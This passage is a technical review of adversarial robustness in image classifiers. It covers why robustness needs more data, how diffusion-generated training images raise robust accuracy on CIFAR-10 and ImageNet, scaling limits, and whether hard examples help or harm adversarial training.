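Here $\mu$ is the unknown class average, $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. A simple learner multiplies each of $n$ training examples by the example's label and averages the results to get an estimate $w$ of $\mu$. It then classifies a new example $x$ by the sign of $w^{\top}x$.

Suppose $d=3072$, every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma=4$, so that any single number is mostly noise. One training example then gives a clean accuracy of about 99.96%, but a robust accuracy of only about 2% if an attacker may shift every number by 0.5. Robust accuracy rises to about 74% with four training examples and to above 99% with ten.

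The difference comes from the errors in $w$. With one training example, each entry of $w$ contains a lot of that example's noise. On a new example these errors mostly cancel, because the new noise has nothing to do with the old. The attacker, however, can shift every number against the corresponding entry of $w$, which lowers the score for the right class by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lvert w_i\rvert .$$

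All the errors then add up instead of cancelling. More training examples shrink them.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that when data come from two Gaussian clouds, robust accuracy can require more examples than clean accuracy by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of $d$, whatever the learning algorithm. Photographs don't follow this distribution, so the theorem doesn't establish how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

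The additional examples don't need human labels. Yair Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that unlabelled examples can close most of the gap in the same Gaussian problem. They also used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, then ran adversarial training on these together with CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the resulting classifier's robust accuracy as 59.53%.

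The benefit of extra real pictures is clearer when the network stays the same. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Doing More with Less*, cite a classifier that reached 57.14% robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional real pictures. Those pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew because it contained offensive images. The withdrawal gave researchers another reason to try generated pictures.

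### From blurry Gaussians to diffusion models

Gowal and colleagues suspected that common ways of altering training pictures fail to improve robustness because the results stay too close to the originals. When they blended pairs of training pictures, 96% of the blends had a training picture as their nearest neighbour. They wanted more varied pictures, even if they were less realistic.

To test this, they fitted a Gaussian to the pixel values of each CIFAR-10 class and drew 100,000 extremely blurry pictures per class. They then tried three proper generators, each trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures: VDVAE, a variational autoencoder; BigGAN, a generative adversarial network; and DDPM, an early diffusion model. They used the same classifier throughout, and each row of the table shows the best mixture of real and generated pictures.

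| Added pictures | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| DDPM | 6.84 | 60.73 |

The Gaussian pictures added 0.93 points. The true gain may be smaller, because ten classifiers trained without generated pictures varied by about 0.39 points, and picking the best of several mixtures tends to overstate the gain. The gain probably isn't zero, since every mixture with 50% to 90% real pictures did better than real pictures alone.

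The diffusion model added 6.29 points, far more than the others. FID alone would not have predicted this gain, because BigGAN's pictures helped only slightly more than the Gaussian ones despite an FID almost nine times better. Variety may also matter. The nearest neighbour came from the same source for 78% of BigGAN's pictures, 58% of the diffusion model's and 41% of real pictures from the web collection. The diffusion model's pictures were about as likely to lie closest to a test picture (20%) as to a training picture (22%), which suggests that most weren't copies of training pictures.

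*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a longer version of the work, raised the figure to 66.10% with 100 million generated pictures and a larger network. It also sets out when generated data would be as good as real data. If the classifier has unlimited capacity, the generator only needs to give every kind of realistic picture some chance of appearing, as long as the labels are right and it almost never produces a picture that fools the labelling classifier. This explains how even blurry pictures could help. If capacity is limited, the generated distribution has to match the real one, which is why a better generator helps more. Guided sampling from sparse regions might improve coverage, but it would make the generated distribution match the real one less closely.

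Vikash Sehwag, who led the work on hardness guidance, also led a 2022 paper on this question, *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. It contains a bound on how well robustness carries over from generated pictures to real ones. Let $R(D)$ be the average distance from a picture in distribution $D$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Then for real data $D$ and generated data $\tilde D$ with the same mix of classes,

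$$\lvert R(D)-R(\tilde D)\rvert\le W(D,\tilde D),$$

where $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the pictures, class by class, to turn one distribution into the other.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated picture lies 1.0 from the nearest error, and a real picture of the same class lies 0.3 from the generated one, then the real picture lies at least 0.7 from the nearest error. Averaging over all pictures gives a bound that holds for every classifier. The bound is probably too loose to guarantee much in practice, because even similar photographs usually differ by far more than an attacker is allowed to change them. On RobustBench, one of the paper's classifiers, trained with 10 million generated pictures, scores 60.27%.

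Wang and colleagues then replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model whose images have a better FID, though people can't see the difference. With the same network design, 1 million images and 800 epochs, robust accuracy was 63.96%, compared with 60.73% in earlier work with DDPM. The better images may not explain the whole gain, because EDM generates each image for a requested class, whereas the earlier work predicted the labels with a classifier. With 50 million images and a larger network, robust accuracy reached 70.69%.

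All these pictures come from the generator's ordinary distribution. For the sets of 1 million, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million pictures and kept the 20% in each class that a classifier scored highest, presumably the clearest examples. For the larger sets, they kept every picture they generated.

A generator trained only on the classifier's own training pictures can still help. It has no new facts about the world, but it can turn 50,000 pictures into millions of plausible variations, which leaves the classifier fewer accidental details to fit. In the run with 50 million generated pictures, four in five of the pictures shown to the classifier were generated. Over 2,000 epochs, training used each generated picture 1.6 times on average and each real one 400 times.

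Generated images improve robustness much more when the generator is trained on more images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 ImageNet classes, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised it to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

### Present figures

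Huang and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million generated images. WRN stands for WideResNet, a common image classifier design, and the numbers after it give its depth and width. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
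| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 with alignment | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Robust accuracy rises by 16 points from the first row to the fourth, but not all of the gain is due to the generated pictures, because the network and the length of training change as well. When Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on the same 50 million pictures for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, its robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%.

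The results depend heavily on the size of the permitted alteration. With a limit of 2 steps instead of 8, the vision transformer in the fourth row has a robust accuracy of 91.10%, compared with 78.58% for the classifier in the first row.

The last row adds a loss that pushes the classifier's internal features for an attacked picture towards those that the diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original. This helps even without generated pictures, raising the first row's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The benefit seems to depend on the features coming from a model that learned to generate pictures. When Huang and colleagues took the features from a similar network that had learned to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy with 1 million generated pictures was 62.62%, below the 63.35% without the added loss.

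On ImageNet, adding 4 million generated pictures to the training data raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. All the networks started from pretrained weights. These gains of 3 to 5 points are better evidence of what generated pictures contribute than the 16-point gain on CIFAR-10.

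Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, changing only the share of generated images in training. Their vision transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, when trained on real images alone, and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit of generated data. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and the one trained on real images alone had only 50,000 and ran for 1,000 epochs without early stopping. Its clean accuracy was only 77.16%. The 6.29-point gain that Gowal and colleagues found with a WideResNet is a more cautious estimate of the benefit of 1 million generated images.

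The vision transformer still reached 73.56% when trained on generated pictures alone. Training it directly on the real pictures as well therefore added almost nothing once the generator had been trained on them.

As of April 2026, 73.71% was still the best CIFAR-10 figure on RobustBench. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for a larger vision transformer after 10,000 epochs, but the leaderboard doesn't list it. On CIFAR-100, they report 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for Wang and colleagues' classifier, the top entry on RobustBench. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0%, using a network with a billion parameters and about a billion real web images. That is well above the results of Huang and colleagues, whose networks are about a tenth of the size.

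### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8 steps and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers trailed the best ordinary one by an average of 5.9 points. The matching is rough because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the classifiers.

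Generated images reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. In the ImageNet comparison, they raised ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy from 71.91% to 74.40% and also made the model more robust. Raising $\beta$ in TRADES, by contrast, usually lowers clean accuracy.

### Would more data close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the size of the network, the number of generated pictures and their quality. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million pictures. To vary the quality, they changed the generator and the number of denoising steps, which gave FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

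$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B}{D^{q}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $A$, $p$ and $q$ are constants, while $B$ and $E$ are larger when the pictures have a worse FID. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither can reduce $E$.

The formula showed that the previous best classifier was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more pictures with the same budget, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. A classifier trained with more computing then reached 73.71%, the highest score on the leaderboard.

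The formula predicts robust accuracy of only about 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect images. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The study's best classifier needed a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

This extrapolates a fitted curve across nearly nine powers of ten, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The curve also describes only WideResNets trained with one recipe. Better designs could follow different curves, and the vision transformers' results suggest that some do. A more reliable conclusion is that adding data and compute to the existing method improves robustness slowly.

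### Pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues think the limit near 90% is partly due to a flaw in the test. Their best classifier misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures after AutoAttack had altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these 2,629 pictures. If they had classified all the others correctly, the team members would have averaged 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked set, close to the predicted limit, and GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

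They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled class clearly enough. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A change of 8 steps is usually too small to turn one animal into another, but it is sometimes enough on blurry 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The same can happen during training, and the classifier then learns from wrong labels.

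The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and the pictures they saw were designed to fool a classifier rather than people. Their accuracy on the 2,629 pictures was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. They must have misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions too, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

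Removing the invalid pictures raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's average from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the classifier is still about 17 points behind people.

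## Do hard examples help or harm adversarial training?

Adversarial training makes every training picture harder, but starting from harder pictures doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the hardest fifth of a training set of real photographs made the classifier more robust. The generated pictures behind the best CIFAR-10 results don't test whether harder pictures help, because they came from the generators' ordinary distributions.

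### Removing the hardest photographs

They scored each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often a classifier got the unaltered image wrong during training. They then adversarially trained classifiers with PGD on all the images, on all but the 10,000 easiest, and on all but the 10,000 hardest. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong automated test similar to AutoAttack, with the usual limit of 8 steps.

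| Training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Robust accuracy rose until about the hardest 20% had been removed, then fell as more were removed.

Hard images seem to harm adversarial training only when the attacker may make fairly large changes. Removing the hardest 10% of training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.56% at a limit of 8 steps and from 71.96% to 72.64% at 4 steps, but lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70% at 2 steps.

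Part of the harm is robust overfitting, which early stopping reduces. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 46.07% for a classifier trained on every image and 48.81% for one trained without the 5,000 hardest. The 51.80% in the table appears to come from the best version of the classifier trained on every image, rather than the last. If so, keeping the best version gains 5.7 points without removing any images, about twice the 2.7 points that removing the hardest images gains at the end of training.

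Removing hard images also changes the class mix, because the hardest images are concentrated in some classes. Lee and colleagues treat birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs as the hard classes. They repeated the removal with TRADES and four measures of difficulty. Removing the hardest 10% overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to between 54.25% and 54.64%. Removing the hardest 10% of each class gave between 53.97% and 54.22%, which is no clear gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the class mix, for example by having fewer cats relative to cars, rather than from removing the hardest images within each class. This weakens the case against low-density generation, which mainly targets rare examples within each class.

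All these differences are small. The tables don't report the spread between runs, and when Gowal and colleagues trained ten otherwise identical classifiers, they varied by about 0.39 points.

### Learning by rote

A hard photograph can make a classifier less robust even when it is correctly labelled. Lee and colleagues think this happens because the adversarial attack makes hard images so much harder that the classifier can only memorise them and learns nothing that carries over to other images.

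They start with a simple classifier that gives the right class a probability of $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the example's distance from the boundary on the correct side and $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. The pull that an example exerts on the weights is roughly proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$. An attack moves the example towards the boundary by $\varepsilon$, so the pull becomes

$$1-\sigma(d-\varepsilon).$$

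With $\varepsilon=1$, the pull of a hard example at distance 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while that of an easy one at distance 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018, so the gap between them nearly doubles. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap widens whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the average of the two distances, provided the hard example starts on the correct side and the examples are about equally large. In real networks, they found that the distance between the classifier's prediction and the label grew a lot with $\varepsilon$ for the 10,000 hardest images but barely changed for the 10,000 easiest.

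They also trained classifiers on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest images. The first row shows ordinary training, and the other rows show adversarial training with three limits.

| Limit in training | Easy: clean (%) | Easy: robust (%) | Hard: clean (%) | Hard: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46 | – | 77.60 | – |
| 2 steps | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| 4 steps | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
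| 8 steps | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The hard images are almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but close to useless for adversarial training at 8 steps, where accuracy is near the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The uneven class mix can't be the whole reason, because ordinary training on the hard images works despite it.

This is the most striking result in the case for harm, but the training set had no easy examples, and nobody proposes to train on rare pictures alone. A classifier that also sees 40,000 ordinary photographs can learn what a dog looks like from those and may then learn more from the rare ones.

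To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained one classifier with the 5,000 hardest images and one without them, then attacked those images. The first classifier got up to 100% of them right and the second got about 0%. Classifiers still had substantial robust accuracy on easy images they had not been trained on. Some of the contrast on hard images comes from how they were selected. Classifiers misclassified these images for most of training, even without an attack, so a classifier that never trained on them is unlikely to get them right under attack.

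The timing also fits the memorisation account. When the learning rate dropped halfway through training, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images. In a smaller experiment, the team started with 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images, and removed the hard ones from one run when the learning rate dropped. Robust accuracy on the test images then rose in that run but fell in the runs that kept the hard images. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the team changed only the training images.

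Finally, they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Clean accuracy at the end of training fell from 86.82% to 82.31%, but robust accuracy fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Correct labels on these images therefore improved robustness very little compared with random labels.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that memorised labels cause robust overfitting, and they showed that TRADES can fit a training set with completely random labels. Chen Liu and colleagues studied hard examples and robust overfitting in the same year. According to Lee and colleagues, Liu's team measured difficulty by average training loss, picked hard examples evenly across the classes, and proposed two remedies: blending each label with the classifier's own past predictions, and reweighting the examples. When Lee and colleagues ran the published code in full adversarial training, blending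 reached 52.87% and reweighting only 21.93%, compared with 53.98% for their own method. However, Lee and colleagues were testing a competing method, and the original results were for a faster kind of adversarial training and for fine-tuning with extra data, so the low score is weak evidence about how well reweighting works in those settings.

### The proof that hard examples do harm

Lee and colleagues also give a proof, in which each image is a list of numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the attacker may shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$. A normal image has one strong feature, whose average is $\eta y$ with $\eta>\varepsilon$, and many weak features, whose averages are smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. A hard image has only the weak features and a "memorisation feature", which is strong while the image is in the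 training set and weak in any new image. In normal images the memorisation feature is 0.

Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $h$ hard images then gives the weak features no weight and weights the strong feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio $m$ to $h$. By the theorems, as $h$ grows, robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard test images, while clean accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones.

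The first problem is the assumption that hard images contain no robust features, which rules out from the start that they could teach the classifier anything robust. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real images don't divide neatly into those with robust features and those without, and their results show this, since robust accuracy fell when they removed more than the hardest 20% of images.

The algebra is a bigger problem. For normal test images, the proof gives a robust accuracy of

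$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\Big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+h^2}}{m},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$ and $b$ is the classifier's bias, a constant that it adds to every score. The number of hard images appears only in $g$, which is 0 if $b$ is 0. Robust accuracy is then $\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon)$ however many hard images the training set contains. The same happens for hard test images, as long as the training set has at least one hard image.

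The proof assumes that the bias $b$ isn't 0. But the two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so the best bias is 0, and the training problem that produces the weights doesn't include a bias. Even with a large bias ($b=0.5$, with $\eta-\varepsilon=1$), adding one hard image for every four normal ones lowers robust accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.1%. In the experiment, removing a similar share of hard images raised it by 1.6 points.

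The proof also assumes an unusually weak attacker, who never changes the memorisation feature of a normal image. Attackers in adversarial training can shift every number in every image. Redoing the calculation with such an attacker shows that the classifier gives the memorisation feature no weight unless hard images make up more than a share $\varepsilon/\eta$ of the training set. This share is one half if the strong feature is twice as large as the permitted shift, so a training set with 20% hard images would then produce no memorisation in this model.

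None of this shows that the conclusion is false. It means that the case for harm has to rest on the experiments.

### Softer labels for harder images

Removing hard images costs clean accuracy, and the right number to remove varies with the dataset and the limit. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the images and make their labels less certain. Label smoothing normally takes some probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over the others. In their version, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, the amount depends on the image. If $s_i$ is its difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, the label gives its own class the probability

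$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i .$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the hardest image of a cat gets a label of 50% cat and about 5.6% for each of the nine other classes. An image of medium difficulty gets 75% cat, and the easiest stays at 100%. Training therefore no longer pushes the classifier toward full confidence on an image that it could only classify correctly by memorizing it.

The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with removing the hardest 10% of images and with ordinary smoothing, which spreads about the same total amount evenly over all images.

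| Treatment | PGD: clean (%) | PGD: robust (%) | TRADES: clean (%) | TRADES: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 54.64 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 54.02 |
| Proportional smoothing | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

Proportional smoothing gave the highest robust accuracy with either kind of training and lost little clean accuracy. It also did best on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose from 27.36% to 29.33% with PGD. Giving hard images less weight worked less well on CIFAR-10 (53.2%), so the hard images must contain something useful.

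Robust accuracy rose more on the hard classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs), from 35.98% to 39.44%, than on the other five, where it rose from 67.62% to 68.66%. This partly addresses the concern about the class mix, at least for smoothing.

The paper also gives a proof that the best amount of smoothing is proportional to difficulty, but the quantity being minimised is linear in each $\lambda_i$. A linear quantity is smallest at one end of its range, so the best choice for each image in this setup would be either full smoothing or none, which amounts to removing everything beyond a threshold. Gradual smoothing worked better in the experiments, but the theory doesn't explain why.

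The result most relevant to generated data comes from training with a million extra images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 57.26% without label smoothing, 57.35% with smoothing for only the real images, 57.62% for only the generated images, and 57.81% for both. Some generated images therefore probably do a little harm when their labels are not smoothed. But smoothing both gained only about half a point, compared with 1.1 points for TRADES without generated images, which suggests that hard examples matter less when the classifier has more data.

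### More weight on what the classifier gets wrong

MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes the opposite approach and gives more weight in adversarial training to examples on which the classifier has little confidence in the right class. In Lee and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, MART scored slightly higher than TRADES under a PGD attack (59.05% versus 58.46%) but lower under the stronger attack (52.19% versus 54.08%).

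A researcher who tested only with PGD would conclude from this that focusing on hard examples helps. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. But adding proportional smoothing to MART raised its robust accuracy to 53.18%, which is at least consistent with the other results.

### Are generated pictures easier than real ones?

Diffusion-generated images may help adversarial training partly because they are easy. Huang and colleagues cite Kai Hu and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that these images are easier to classify than the real data.

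In possibly related work, Huang and colleagues counted how many directions of a robust classifier's internal features are needed to recover 99% of its clean accuracy, starting with the directions along which the features vary most. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained without generated pictures needed 14 directions, and one trained with them needed 11. The generated pictures thus seem to teach a slightly simpler way of telling the classes apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the pictures, which most earlier work credits for the gains, may not be the most important factor.

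However, needing few directions isn't what makes a classifier robust. Their own method, which aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's, also improved robustness, yet a classifier trained with it but without generated pictures needed 42 directions.

Ordinary generated pictures also dilute the hard real ones. The hardest 10,000 photographs are 20% of CIFAR-10. In Wang and colleagues' run with 50 million generated pictures, only one in five pictures shown to the classifier was real, so those photographs made up 4% of the total. Adding easy pictures therefore has some of the effect of removing hard ones, although the classifier still trained on each hard photograph many times. If dilution accounts for much of the benefit, replacing the ordinary generated pictures with rare ones would undo that benefit.

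### Pushing the classes apart

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) asked which generated images are best for adversarial training. The theory behind their method favours easy examples, even though the method involves "hard negative mining".

The theory uses two Gaussian clouds, like the example that showed why robustness needs more data. The real classes have averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The generated examples come from clouds with the same spread but with averages $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$, so they are easier to tell apart than real ones if $c$ is above 1, and harder if it is below. A classifier trained on the few real examples labels them. To guarantee a robust error of at most 0.1%, the number of generated examples that suffices is

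$$\tilde n = \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of real examples, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ the attacker's limit. Doubling the distance between the classes halves the number needed.

In simulations, ten generated examples gave a robust accuracy of 46.1% at $c=0.5$ (hard examples), 65.6% at $c=1$ and 76.0% at $c=1.5$ (easy, exaggerated examples). Ten real examples gave 68.4%, less than the exaggerated ones. With 100 generated examples, the three accuracies were 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.4%, so the advantage of easy examples over hard ones shrank from 30 points to 5.

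In Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' Gaussian example, by contrast, training points close to the boundary were more useful. The two results are compatible because the setups differ. In their example, every label is correct, so a point close to the boundary helps locate it precisely. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the classes overlap, so a point in the middle could belong to either one, and the classifier that labels it is often wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' learner also only averages the points, so it gains nothing special from those near the boundary.

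If a classifier should be robust as well as accurate, and every entry of $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the ideal generated data have averages proportional to $\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf{1}$, which is $\mu$ with the attacker's limit subtracted from every entry. Exaggerating the difference between the classes is therefore not quite the best choice. With a limit of 0.2, a strong feature of 1 becomes 0.8 and a weak one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, so the strong feature goes from about three times as large as the weak one to eight times as large. The ideal pictures would be unrealistic because the clues that an attacker can easily erase would be fainter than they really are. There is no reason to expect a sampler that looks for low density to produce such pictures.

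To push real classes apart, Ouyang and colleagues generate pictures in batches and compare them with one another. Let $f$ be a feature extractor, $x_p$ a partner that the picture $x$ should resemble, and $\tau$ a constant. The simplest of their losses is

$$\ell(x,x_p)=-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x_k)/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the other pictures in the batch. At each step the sampler replaces the predicted noise $\hat n$ with

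$$\hat n+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(x_t,x_p).$$

Removing the predicted noise during sampling lowers the loss, which moves the generated picture towards its partner and away from the rest. The simple loss also pushes apart pictures of the same class, so a variant concentrates on similar-looking pictures from other classes, called "hard negatives". "Hard" refers to these comparison pictures, and the generated picture itself should become easier to classify. In a two-class toy example, the guided samples lay further apart and varied much less than the real data.

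The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. DDPM is the original method of sampling from the diffusion model, and DDIM is a faster one.

| Generated pictures | DDIM (%) | DDIM, guided (%) | DDPM (%) | DDPM, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

Robust accuracy was 50.42% without generated images. Adding a million ordinary generated images raised it by about 9 percentage points, and guiding the generator toward hard examples changed that result by between −0.12 and +0.71 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. On a traffic-sign dataset, guidance raised robust accuracy from 56.01% to 56.27%, which is also about the size of the variation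 between runs.

The number of pictures mattered more than guidance. With either sampler, 200,000 guided pictures did worse than a million unguided ones. Guidance had only a small effect. If the difficulty of generated pictures were very important for robustness, guidance that makes the classes more distinct should have helped more, unless it hardly changed the pictures. But it changed some of them a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues saw pictures switch to a different category, which would make their labels wrong if the labels were fixed in advance.

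### Mislabelled, or just too few?

Lee and colleagues selected images by difficulty and did not measure their rarity. Their hardest fifth probably mixes mislabelled images, blurry ones that could show several things, and clear pictures of something unusual. The mislabelled images need to be removed or relabelled, and the blurry ones need softer labels, but a clear photograph of an odd-looking dog may be harmful only because the training set has few others like it.

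The two-Gaussian example from the discussion of data shows how this could happen. One training example was enough for high clean accuracy there, but high robust accuracy took about ten. Similarly, if the training set contains only one photograph of an overturned truck, a classifier could learn enough from it to recognise other overturned trucks but not enough to resist an attack on those images. Training on such small subpopulations would then raise clean accuracy but not robust accuracy, much as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Feldman's argument for fitting lone examples would still hold for clean accuracy.

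On this account, the remedy is more pictures of overturned trucks, which low-density generation is supposed to provide. But the new pictures would have to differ from the original in more than colour and crop, because the errors from one photograph don't average out over ten copies of it. A generator trained on only one picture of an overturned truck may not be able to produce such pictures.

The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement. Sorscher's rule is to keep easy examples when data are scarce, and 50,000 images are scarce for adversarial training even if they are plenty for ordinary training. When Lee and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 down to 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images, dropping the hard half also helped ordinary training, though less than it helped adversarial training. Two other results fit this explanation. Smoothing helps less with a million generated pictures,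 and the advantage of easy examples shrinks in Ouyang and colleagues' simulations. Neither result shows that hard examples ever become better than easy ones, only that the difference gets smaller.

Network size could matter for a similar reason, since a small network may have to memorise what a larger one can learn properly. Lee and colleagues used one network for nearly all their experiments, so we can't tell from their results whether size matters.

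Hard generated pictures are also more likely than real ones to be mislabelled. If hard photographs harm adversarial training even when people labelled them, hard generated pictures could easily do more harm.

### A test of ordinary against rare pictures

The missing experiment would compare classifiers trained on ordinary pictures with classifiers trained on the same number of low-density pictures, all else equal. It wouldn't need a new sampler, because Wang and colleagues have released the 50 million CIFAR-10 pictures they generated, which Huang and colleagues train on. The pictures could be ranked by distance to their nearest neighbours in the feature space of an unrelated network, and the rarest 2% of each class would make a set of a million. Taking the same share of every class would avoid the problem with the class mix.

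Four sets of a million would be enough to separate the explanations:

- a random selection of ordinary pictures;
- the rarest pictures in each class;
- the most typical pictures in each class;
- ordinary pictures with as many wrong labels as people find in a sample of the rare set.

Each classifier would be trained on one of the sets plus the 50,000 real photographs, using the same recipe. A WideResNet trained with TRADES for 400 epochs would be a good choice, because its score with a million ordinary pictures is already known. Robust accuracy would have to be reported for the whole test set and separately for its rarest 1,000 images. At a robust accuracy of about 64%, the sampling error is about half a percentage point for the full 10,000 images and about 1.5 points for 1,000. Testing all the classifiers on the same images removes much of this error from the comparison, but each one should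 still be trained several times.

If the rare set did worse than the ordinary one, and the set with wrong labels did equally badly, wrong labels would be the cause and better checking could fix the problem. If the rare set did worse than even the wrongly labelled one, rarity itself would be harmful. High robust accuracy on the rare training images but none on rare test images would then point to memorisation. The rare set might instead lower overall robust accuracy but raise it on the rarest 1,000 images, which is the kind of trade-off seen without attacks.

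Repeating the comparison with 50,000 and 500,000 pictures from each set, and with a larger network, would show whether the result depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. All the pictures come from unguided sampling, so the test would also avoid the distortions that guidance adds. Training on the million rare pictures would have to work better than training on the million ordinary ones, at least on rare images, to justify a guided sampler's extra computation.

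## Can generated hard examples replace adversarial training?

Generated hard examples probably can't replace adversarial training as a defense against small perturbations, because the two methods train a classifier on different parts of the input space. Adversarial training searches a small ball around each real picture, and nearly all of that ball lies off the data manifold. A generator can move much further from a real picture, for example from an upright bus to an overturned one, but its images stay on or near the manifold.

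### Do small perturbations leave the manifold?

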